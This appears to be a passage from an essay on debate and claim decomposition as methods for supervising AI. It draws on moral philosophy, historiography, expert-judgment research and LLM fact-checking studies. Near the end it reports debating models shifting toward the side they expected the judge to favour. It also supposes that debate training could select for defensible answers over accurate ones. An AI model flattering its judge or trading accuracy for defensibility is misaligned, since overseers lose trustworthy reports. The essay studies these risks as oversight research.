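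In their later work, Barnes and Christiano made this objection a standard part of every round. They call it the meta-debate, a further question about which answer is better, given the claims made so far. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that Germany alone caused the war. He says that it promised to support Austria-Hungary, rejected a British proposal for a peace conference, declared war on Russia and invaded Belgium. These claims are all true, so his opponent would lose a debate about any one of them. She chooses the meta-debate instead, and points out that Austria-Hungary chose to attack Serbia and that Russia ordered general mobilisation before Germany did.

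The debaters can then break down the further question too, but that round ends with the same kind of question. When the debate stops there, the judge has to decide which answer the claims support. This is easy if there is an agreed rule for combining them, such as addition in the debate about prime numbers. Responsibility has no such rule, so the judge has to weigh the claims together, which the tree was supposed to make unnecessary. The remedy still helps, because she has only a few claims to weigh and has heard what the first debater left out. But each side can always add another true fact, and no rule determines when they have mentioned enough.

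The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the war would not have happened without Germany's decisions, or that Germany's leaders deserve most of the blame. A dishonest debater can defend the first meaning and then draw conclusions from the second. Barnes and colleagues found the same trick in their physics debates, where "the iceberg" sometimes included the air trapped inside it and sometimes did not. Their remedy lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, which has no access to the later argument and so can't choose the meaning that suits it. This would force the debater to define "responsible", but the judge would still have to decide how much blame each government deserves.

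### Historical interpretation on the five tests

A judge can check many of the leaf claims in a work of history, often by comparing a sentence with a document. She may need a translator, and an expert to confirm that the document is genuine. Claims about what would have happened if events had gone differently are as hard to check as the conditional steps in a forecast, and knowing what actually happened doesn't help much.

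A reader can check quotations, dates and some omissions one at a time. An interpretation of a document is much harder to check on its own when the document's meaning depends on what its author had said and done before. Mink was right that the importance of an event depends on the account it belongs to, but Ankersmit's version of holism is too strong.

The rule for combining claims is the weakest point. Probability theory can in principle combine evidence that a particular event took place, but historians have no agreed rule for turning a set of events into a judgment about responsibility.

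Sensitivity is often low, because a good interpretation rests on many sources and can still hold if several are discarded. This is less reassuring when the sources share a motive or the historian has selected them, as with Hitler's adjutants.

Coverage is nearly as serious a problem as the combining rule. A critic can show that a history leaves out something important, but nobody can show that it includes everything that matters, because people who ask different questions about the past will disagree about what matters.

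## How far does a moral judgment break down?

Historians who agreed on every fact about 1914 could still disagree about how much blame each government deserved, because assigning blame is partly a moral judgment. The parts of such a judgment are easier to see in a smaller case.

### A promise and a stranger

Maya has promised to drive her friend Tom to a job interview. On the way to his house, she finds a cyclist with a broken leg beside an empty country road. Here is a tree for the claim that she should stay and help:

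- Maya should stay with the cyclist, although this means breaking her promise.
  - Facts
    - The cyclist can't walk, and an ambulance will take 40 minutes. (Checkable by looking and by phoning)
    - If Maya stays, Tom will miss his interview. (A forecast)
  - Concepts
    - What Maya said to Tom was a promise, not just a statement of her plans. (Partly checkable from her words)
  - Principles
    - Breaking a promise counts against an act. (Not checkable without relying on somebody's moral views)
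    - Helping a person in serious need counts in favour of an act. (The same)
  - Weighing
    - The cyclist's need outweighs the promise. (No agreed rule)

A judge can investigate the facts as she would any others. The principles are harder to investigate, partly because they can be read in two ways, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. On the absolute reading, breaking a promise is always wrong overall. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise makes an act worse, but something else may make up for it.

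If moral principles were absolute, a moral judgment would break down cleanly, since a judge would only have to find one principle that applied. But absolute principles that conflict can't all be true. If breaking a promise is always wrong and helping an injured stranger is always right, then staying with the cyclist is both wrong and right. Contributory principles can conflict without contradiction, but they don't determine how Maya should weigh them against each other. Some philosophers rank the principles by importance, which would supply a rule, but the ranking would have to hold in every case, and it is hard to believe that either promises or other people's needs always come first.

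### Do moral considerations add up?

The simplest combining rule is addition. Each consideration gets a weight, positive if it favours an act and negative if it counts against it, and Maya should choose the act with the highest total. This rule would suit a claim tree well, because a judge could assess each weight separately. Philosophers have objected to it on several grounds.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes that break this rule organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives some everyday examples, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish. A moral version of the argument runs as follows:

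1. Happiness is good in itself.
2. If the values of the parts simply add up, more happiness always makes a situation better.
3. A torturer's enjoyment of his work does not make the situation better.
4. So the values of the parts do not simply add up.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that examples of this kind leave out one of the parts. When a virtuous person is happy, it is also good that she has what she deserves, and when a vicious person is happy, it is bad that he doesn't. Once desert is counted as a separate part, the values add up again. Schwarz treats additivity as a constraint on how we should describe our values, so he takes an apparent counterexample as a reason to revise the list of parts. This may well preserve additivity, but it doesn't help much with checking each part separately, because nobody can tell whether a person deserves his happiness by looking at the happiness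 alone.

The American philosopher Shelly Kagan attacked the adding up of moral factors in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). His target was a common style of argument that compares two cases differing in a single factor. The best-known example comes from James Rachels, who used it in 1975 to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting someone die:

1. Smith drowns his young cousin to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die.
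2. The only difference is that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
3. Smith and Jones behave equally badly.
4. If killing were worse in itself, it would make a difference in every such pair of cases.
5. So killing is not worse in itself.

Kagan rejected the fourth step. It would be true if killing added a fixed amount of wrongness to every case, but the factors may combine in another way, such as by multiplying. Suppose a death scores 10, killing doubles the score, and self-defence multiplies it by zero. Killing an innocent person then scores 20 and letting one die scores 10, but in self-defence both score 0. Under this rule, killing matters in general even though it makes no difference in self-defence.

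If Kagan is right, comparing two cases that differ in only one moral factor shows what difference that factor makes in those cases, and perhaps in no others. The factors could still combine by an exact rule, such as multiplication instead of addition, but his argument removes the easiest way to find that rule.

### Reasons that change sides

Dancy goes further and denies that a consideration has a fixed force to begin with. His holism of reasons resembles the Duhem-Quine holism about evidence. The argument has four steps:

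1. A fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it.
2. What a fact contributes therefore depends on the rest of the case.
3. A moral principle says that a certain kind of fact always contributes in the same way.
4. So moral thinking does not depend on having such principles.

In one of Dancy's examples, the fact that an act is against the law is usually a reason not to do it, but may be a reason to do it if the law interferes in private life and somebody wants to protest. Maya's promise could lose its force in a similar way. If Tom invented the interview to get a free ride into town, she arguably has no reason to keep her word. If she did have a reason but the cyclist's need outweighed it, she would still owe Tom an apology.

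Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. The law may matter only because breaking it tends to harm people or treat them unfairly, and those facts may always count in the same direction. Crisp suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. If he is right, a tree that goes deep enough will reach leaves that count the same way in every case. But people who disagree about morality often disagree about which reasons are ultimate.

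According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists, who share Dancy's doubts about principles, also believe that no finite rule combines the reasons in a case into a verdict. Without such a rule, he argued, it is hard to say what "counts in favour" means, because a reason seems to be something that moves the verdict in a certain direction. Other philosophers have disputed this argument. If it succeeds, anyone who gives up the combining rule also loses the separate reasons, which leaves no moral claims to check one at a time.

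### Putting the exceptions into the principle

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross listed several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others. Each duty always counts, but a stronger one can override it. In an example very close to Maya's, he thought it right to miss an appointment made for some trivial purpose to help the victims of an accident.

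Ross also argued that keeping a promise matters beyond the good it produces. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought one should keep the promise. He accepted that a much larger difference could justify breaking it, but gave no formula for how large it must be. His theory lets a judge check separately whether there is a promise and whether it counts against leaving Tom behind, but the judge must still do all the weighing afterwards.

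Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles. They accept that reasons can change with context, but reject the third step of Dancy's argument, because a principle can include the conditions under which a reason stops counting. For example, the principle "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless it is malicious" has no exceptions, even though pleasure doesn't always count in favour of an act. McKeever and Ridge argue that wise people could not judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of conditions affected reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that even wise people may fail in a completely new kind of case.

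If McKeever and Ridge are right, the judge has to check only the promise and a list of conditions, which would restore a useful kind of local check. They argue that such a list exists but don't provide it. Writing one is difficult because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes, exceptions often have exceptions of their own. For example, a promise obtained by a lie may not bind Maya, unless the lie was about something she didn't care about.

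Brad Hooker and others include a promise's circumstances in the reason to keep it. On this view, Maya's reason is that she promised freely, without being deceived, to do something permissible, and that Tom has not released her. This fuller reason may always count in favour of driving him. Checking it is still fairly local, since every part concerns one promise, but it doesn't settle how much the promise matters compared with the cyclist's broken leg.

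One could add "and nothing more important is at stake" to the principle so that it yields a verdict. Richard Holton similarly proposes that sound moral principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it", meaning that no other principle overrides them in the case at hand. To check that clause, the judge has to consider everything else that matters in the case. The judge therefore still does the weighing, but inside a single leaf, where it is harder to notice.

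### Principles and cases support each other

Philosophers seldom start with a set of principles and apply them downwards. The American philosopher John Rawls described a different method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971):

1. Collect judgments about particular cases that people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake.
2. Look for principles that would explain those judgments.
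3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever seems less certain.
4. Repeat this until the principles and the judgments fit together.

For example, the judgment that Maya should stay might suggest the principle that one should always prevent the most serious harm. But that principle also implies that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people then reject the principle, though a few accept the conclusion. In 1979, Norman Daniels argued for a wider version of the method, in which the principles must also fit background theories, such as theories about what a person is or what morality does for a society.

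The surgeon case is evidence against the principle, but a principle that explains many other judgments can also be evidence against a judgment about a single case. Because support runs both ways, the claims form a network rather than a tree. Someone who traces the support for a judgment about one case will reach a principle, then other cases, and eventually perhaps the first case again. Debaters could break the circle by treating certain judgments as needing no further support, but anyone who dislikes the conclusion then has a reason to question those judgments again.

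A judge can still check parts of a network for consistency. Nearly all philosophers on both sides of the dispute about principles accept that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If a debater says Maya may break her promise but another driver may not, the judge can ask what the difference is. But any two cases will differ somehow, and which differences matter is another moral question.

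A consistent network of moral beliefs can still be wrong. Peter Singer and other critics have objected that reflective equilibrium may only make our prejudices consistent. Daniels hoped that background theories would provide an independent check, but they can do so only if people did not choose them to fit the same prejudices.

### What would make a moral leaf true?

A moral judgment might count as correct if it matches the judge's own view after careful reflection. A debate could then help Maya by reminding her of something she had overlooked, such as a neighbour who could drive Tom instead. But it could show at most what she would think after hearing the best case for each side. A judge with different values might reach the opposite verdict without either debate having gone wrong.

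If there are moral facts, the judge can be mistaken about them, and other people may share her mistakes. For centuries, many educated people accepted slavery. Checking individual claims at random would not have helped them, because they would have approved the false ones every time. If they had judged a debate about slavery, they would have rewarded whoever defended it most skilfully.

Philosophers disagree about which standard is right. David Chalmers's *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* reports a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, which asked about moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts. Of those who replied, 56% accepted or leaned towards it, 28% rejected it, and the rest gave other answers.

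Chalmers also explains why arguments have done so little to reduce such disagreements. Proofs start from axioms and experiments from observations that almost everyone accepts, but a philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always includes a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much else. People who dislike the conclusion work backwards until they find that premise. The result, he writes, is typically "not agreement but sophisticated disagreement". Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, have responded to the surgeon case in this way. Many now defend a two-level theory, on which surgeons should follow ordinary rules against killing because those rules produce the most welfare in the long run.

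Breaking a moral argument down can show two people exactly where they disagree, but defending the disputed claim takes another argument, and one of them may deny a premise of that argument too. Chalmers allows that a good argument may still persuade someone who is undecided, as the judge in a debate often is. He also thinks arguments can refute very specific views, even if they rarely settle the large questions.

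The survey suggests that judgments about particular cases may make better leaves than general theories. Asked whether to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, 68% of respondents favoured turning it and 8% opposed it. Support for general theories of ethics was much lower, at 26% for deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, 24% for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 18% for virtue ethics.

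### Grading moral reasoning item by item

Researchers can grade the reasoning behind a moral judgment without deciding which verdict is right. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write criteria for 1,000 difficult scenarios. In one, someone asks whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, for a total of 23,018. A criterion might require the answer to mention a certain person's interests, or to explain how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something essential to −3 for something very harmful. A language model decides whether an answer meets each one. The score is a weighted sum, scaled so that meeting every positive criterion and no negative ones gives 100.

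These leaves are reasonably easy to check. When two experts separately graded the same answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. But the scores don't show which verdict is right, and Chiu and colleagues did not intend them to. For 30 of the scenarios, they had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions. The two sides' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

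The models' written reasoning met about 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only about 48% of those on integrating different considerations. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the shortfall comes from the criteria, which would make the gap weaker evidence that weighing considerations is the hard part. The experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet, each about a single point, but many criteria combined several points or required one particular line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had one language model rewrite any criterion that was too specific and another review the changes. This altered 44% of the 11,450 criteria they examined, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

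The increase shows that the scores depend heavily on wording, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. Even a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89 on the new version. Zhu and Lazar say this kind of grading cannot yet test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the considerations behind it.

The study also suggests that the experts' lists may have been incomplete. When models wrote criteria, the three strongest captured 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists. In 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts, the models' lists still contained more than twice as many unmatched items as the experts' lists. Many of those items were about presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and may not be moral considerations. But others concerned deception or dignity, which a careful expert would probably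 have wanted to include.

### Debates without an answer key

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests debate on subjective questions. It starts with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and keeps the 145 on which all four debating models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) give consistent answers when the wording changes. Each debater has three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chooses the winner. The two sides write their arguments at the same time in some debates and take turns in others. The paper also tests consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions.

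Carro and colleagues measured how often the judge chose the same answer to a question when different models argued about it. The judge did so 84.5% of the time when the debaters wrote at the same time, 85.9% when they took turns, and 77.7% in consultancy. Choosing at random would have given roughly 60%. Carro and colleagues think the judge's existing beliefs played a substantial part. However, some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut, so the judge may also have been recognising the better answer. Nobody can separate these explanations without knowing which answers are correct. On factual claims, by contrast, researchers can measure whether debate helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

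The debaters in the 2025 study were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters and the judge may have learned similar moral views from similar training data. If so, a debater arguing for its own view was often also arguing for the judge's, and would have had an advantage even if that view was wrong. The advantage is also harder to credit to better arguments, because when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

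Some influences on the judge clearly had nothing to do with morality. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in almost every pairing. The debating models also tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. The researchers had told them that the judge held opposing views, and they often abandoned their original position.

### Moral judgments on the five tests

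A moral judgment breaks down into factual claims and moral claims. A judge can check the factual claims as well as any other facts, but she can check the moral ones only against her own views or those of people she trusts. This makes them harder to check than claims about history, where a document can at least prove a historian wrong.

A checker can verify separately whether Maya made a promise and whether Tom has released her from it. It is harder to check separately how the promise bears on what she should do, because other facts about the case can change that. Generalists may be right that these changes follow a pattern, but nobody has stated the pattern in a way that both they and particularists accept.

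The rule for combining individual claims into a moral judgment is the weakest point, as it is in historical interpretation. The problem is worse for moral judgments because moral philosophers disagree about whether a rule for weighing reasons exists, while historians agree that some accounts fit the evidence better than others.

Moral judgments vary a great deal in how sensitive they are to factual mistakes. Saving a drowning child would still matter more than keeping a lunch appointment even if we had several details wrong. In a close case, one small correction can reverse the judgment, and a fact such as that Tom invented the interview can remove a reason altogether.

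Coverage is poor because a debater can always raise another person's interests or another comparable case. The judge can't dismiss a new consideration as irrelevant without making a further moral judgment.

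## Are claims with clean trees more likely to be true?

Maya may be right to stay with the cyclist even if nobody can write a tree for that judgment that every stranger would accept, and a good lawyer can write a tidy tree for the innocence of a guilty client. A clean tree doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, but it may still be evidence for one. The question in the heading can mean three things:

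- Are people's beliefs more reliable in fields where arguments break down well?
- Within one field, are claims with checkable trees true more often than claims without them?
- Does breaking a claim down make a judge more accurate about it?

Mathematicians may be more reliable than historians for reasons that have little to do with how cleanly their claims break down into trees. A badly made tree can also mislead a judge about a claim she would have judged correctly without it.

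### How much is a passing tree worth?

Suppose a judge considers 200 claims in one field, and half of them are true. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Somebody can write a tree that passes her checks for 60 of the 100 true claims and for 20 of the 100 false ones. Then 80 claims have a passing tree and 60 of those are true, so a passing tree raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 75%. Of the 120 claims without one, 40 are true, so the absence of a passing tree lowers the probability to 33%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

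> P(true | passes) = P(passes | true) × P(true) / P(passes)

Here it gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The judge learns something only because true claims pass three times as often as false ones. If a skilled advocate can get 50 of the false claims to pass, 110 claims pass and only 60 of them are true, so a claim with a passing tree has only about a 55% chance of being true. The absence of a passing tree also becomes weaker evidence that a claim is false, because 40 of the remaining 90 claims are true. The judge may not notice the change, since the advocate's trees pass the same checks as the honest ones.

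The starting probability matters too. If only 10% of the claims were true and trees passed at the same rates as before, a passing tree would raise the probability that a claim is true to just 25%. A formal proof is much better evidence, because almost no false statement has one that passes. This holds even though many true statements have no known proof. But a judge who took the lack of a tree to mean that a claim was false would reject 40 of the 100 true claims in the example.

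### Are fields that break down well more reliable?

In *Competence in Experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions where researchers had found good expert judgment with those where they had found poor judgment. Weather forecasters, astronomers, accountants and livestock judges did well. Clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers did badly. Among the features he thought typical of the reliable professions was that experts could break their problems into parts.

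The other features included predictable problems, repetitive tasks and feedback, and the features tend to occur together. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, while a parole officer may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and never learns what a prisoner she kept inside would have done. The comparison therefore can't show that breaking problems down is what makes experts reliable.

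People can also be reliable at something they can't explain. Professional chicken sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks by sex, are right about 98% of the time after looking for less than half a second. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar gave novices simple instructions about which structure to look at and what shape to look for. On a set of 18 photographs, the novices improved from slightly better than guessing to about the level of professionals. So part of this skill could be broken down into something a stranger could check, but the professionals had been reliable long before anyone wrote the instructions.

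### Judging an argument one step at a time

In an experiment published in 2020, Ought tested whether passing trees can separate true claims from false ones. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a tree of sub-claims and quotations from the review to support the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotations that undermined the steps.

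At least four other participants judged each step. Each judge saw only the claim and the evidence offered for and against it, not the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. A tree passed only if every step passed. The larger trees averaged about four steps.

Without any evidence the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when they had to choose, they got 20 out of 51 right. Evidence helped:

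| What the judges saw | True claims that passed | False claims that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

On the figures in the last row, a passing tree would raise a 50% probability to about 91%, much better than in the invented example. But the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the researchers had to decide how sceptical a judge to follow and how high an estimate to require. They chose these settings separately for each row, after seeing the results, to keep false passes rare. For their error analysis, they used a simpler setting, in which a step passed if the 25th-percentile estimate was above 50%. With that setting, 12 of the 24 true claims passed, but so did 9 of the 25 false ones, so a passing tree would raise 50% to only about 58%.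 The results also don't show that adding sub-claims was better than giving quotations alone.

Eight of the nine false claims passed partly because judges did not notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading, but not that he was excited about the politics. He was in fact praising the film's artistic treatment of history. The critic of the tree could answer only with quotations, so had no way to point out this gap.

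Other evidence was misleading out of context. The claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on quotations from a review that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Someone reading the whole review could tell this from details such as one character's college degree, but those details were hard to fit into a short quotation.

Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed to eight of these, and better quality control might have prevented them. In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review describes the small humiliations that a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole gives a favourable impression of the film, but no single sentence does. Larger trees might capture such effects, as Ought hoped, but they also have more steps that a judge can wrongly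 reject.

### Formulas against experts

Stronger evidence shows that breaking a judgment down can help when the parts are few and the rule for combining them is fixed. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as whether a student would succeed or a prisoner would reoffend. In each study, experts judged each case as a whole, and researchers put a few facts about the same case into a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well as the experts in almost every study.

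In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can predict better than people do even when its weights aren't the best possible. In one of his examples, a University of Oregon admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants correlated only 0.19 with the ratings that teachers gave the same students a few years later. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, previous grades and the quality of the student's college correlated 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what information to look for but bad at combining it.

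*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two did about equally well in the rest.

Such a formula is a claim tree with a single level. Somebody checks each fact separately, and a rule adds up the results. The clear combining rule is an advantage because the same facts always produce the same answer, while a tired expert may be inconsistent. Low sensitivity is another advantage, because a small error in one score usually changes the total only slightly.

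A formula can leave out a fact that decides a particular case. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts very accurately whether a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record. Such exceptions exist, although experts do worse than formulas overall partly because they see exceptions too often. The evidence also comes from repeated decisions whose outcomes people eventually learn. Researchers could test the formulas against those outcomes, and no advocate was choosing the factors to win an argument. The studies are therefore good evidence for trees with a tested combining rule, but much weaker evidence for trees written for a single disputed claim.

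### Fact-checking in parts

Automated fact-checking allows a more direct comparison, because a program can judge the same claim both whole and in parts. Typically, one language model splits the claim into sub-claims, and another compares each with evidence. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains why this should help. If the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim and contradicts a third, a model that judges the whole claim may give too much weight to the support and accept the claim. If it judges the parts separately and one refuted part is enough to refute the claim, support for the other parts can't outweigh the contradiction.

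The results have nevertheless been mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims made almost no difference for GPT-4 and produced both gains and losses for specialised checkers, although it required two to four times as much computation. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made checks of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the central facts.

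In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied when splitting claims helps. They split 399 complicated rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the whole claims in several conditions. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on true and false claims and is 1 for a perfect checker.

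| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, and only the matching evidence for each | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims with matching evidence but no labels | 0.549 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels and matching evidence | 0.596 |
| Sub-claims with the model's own labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

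Splitting clearly helped when each sub-claim came with its own evidence and a correct label. But a fact-checker doesn't start with the correct labels, so 0.627 is an upper limit on what to expect in practice. Scores with the model's own labels also varied more from run to run. On MMM-Fact, a dataset covering many subjects, the sub-claims had neither labels nor matching evidence, and splitting lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688.

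The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. When Akhter and colleagues used a simpler network to label the sub-claims, the labels were considerably less accurate than Qwen3-14B's, but with matching evidence the final verdicts were almost as good, at 0.584. They think this is because the network labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen3-14B, and an "unverified" label does less damage further up the tree than a confident mistake. The drawback of labelling so cautiously was that the network identified only about 4% of the false sub-claims.

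The size of the parts also matters. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of splitting sentences and longer answers. The paper's own method produced about eight sub-claims on average and scored 71.8 out of 100. A method that produced about 23 scored 65.5, and one that produced fewer than two scored 65.9. Very fine splitting generated useless claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Very coarse splitting left false parts undetected inside larger claims. On one set of long answers, the coarse method recognised 94% of the well-supported answers but only 8% of the others. The methods differed in other ways too, so the number of sub-claims may not explain the whole gap.

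That coarse method came from Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), who found in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that different checking models work best with sub-claims of different sizes. In their own tests, adjusting the splits to suit the checker raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. The method did less well in a later comparison, which suggests that the best way to split a claim depends heavily on the material and the checker.

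### What gets lost between the parts

Careful splitting can still give a poor result. *VetScore* (2026) describes a manual check of 120 passages that a program had split into claims. Only 11 had problems, most of them minor. But even accurate sub-claims can leave out the connection between them. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister resigned because of a critical report. A program might split this into "the minister resigned" and "there was a critical report". Both could be true even if she resigned because of illness.

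*TriQua* (2026) proposes attaching qualifiers to each basic fact so that a checker can examine the details in context. This should help when the missing information is, for example, a date or a condition, but it can't guarantee that the parts together mean the same as the original claim. The survey *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

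The survey also describes a case in which the connections are exact. VeriFin, a system for checking financial claims, compares them with the data that companies have filed and uses a logic program to check the arithmetic. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. Almost no false claim gets a passing tree here, because the combining rule is arithmetic.

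*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) argues that in ordinary language, a claim can follow validly from true premises and still mislead people. For example, a sentence that mentions John and Marilyn's fight and then their break-up suggests that the fight led to the break-up. If John had decided to leave Marilyn before the fight, the sentence is misleading, even though both events happened in that order.

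*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests a related trick with texts made entirely of true statements, rearranged to suggest a false story. Programs that checked the statements one at a time did badly, and so did language models that read the whole text, which scored below 65% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. So a checker can be misled even when it reads everything together. A checker that also compared the order of events did better. In effect, this comparison added the missing claim to the tree.

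### When giving reasons makes a judgment worse

People can also make their own judgments worse by trying to explain them. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked with the help of trained tasters. Some students just rated the jams, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking. Others first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and for them the correlation was only 0.11.

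Wilson and Schooler suggest this happens because people mention reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then change their opinions to fit. The experiment was small, and a student who disagrees with professional tasters is not necessarily wrong about which jam she likes. In 1999 Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine tested a task with clearer right answers. They had basketball fans predict college tournament games, and those who analysed their reasons did worse than those who did not.

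The most thorough replication tested a related effect that Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990, in which describing a face makes it harder to recognise. In 2014, more than twenty laboratories repeated the experiment. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery and later tried to pick the robber out of a line-up. Those who wrote a description of him shortly before the line-up were 16 percentage points less likely to identify him correctly than those who did not. When participants wrote the description immediately after the video and waited before seeing the line-up, the difference was 4 points.

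Giving reasons can also improve a judgment. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of their answers. People are usually too sure, but writing down a reason why the chosen answer might be wrong made their confidence more realistic, while writing down a reason in its favour did not. This is mildly encouraging for debate, in which an opponent supplies the reasons against. These experiments are mainly evidence about how having to produce a tree affects the person who does it, since none of them gave a tree to an independent judge.

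### Defensible answers and accurate answers

Someone who has to explain why she likes a jam may end up preferring the jam whose merits she can describe. Training an AI system to defend its answers could have a similar effect on a larger scale, by selecting for answers that are easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano think that an expert can often have good reason to be 90% confident of something, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that supports this confidence and that a layperson could check step by step. One obstacle is that she uses concepts that laypeople lack, and the argument becomes much longer without them. Another is that she may trust those concepts because of long experience, not because she has derived them from simpler principles. For example, a harbour pilot might know from the look of the water that the current is about to turn, without being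 able to say which ripples show it.

They suggest that there are broadly two ways of knowing things, reasoning step by step and generalising from data. Debate is a way to check the reasoning. To supervise a system that relies on generalisation, developers may need a way to trust what it has learned from data without making it argue for each answer.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a paper that mainly presents datasets of flawed solutions, gives an example of how training by debate could go wrong. An AI debater sees an incomplete document and has to convince a judge which word is most likely to come next. It may notice statistical patterns that make one word the best guess, but be unable to explain them. If another word is easier to defend, the training might teach it to choose that word instead.

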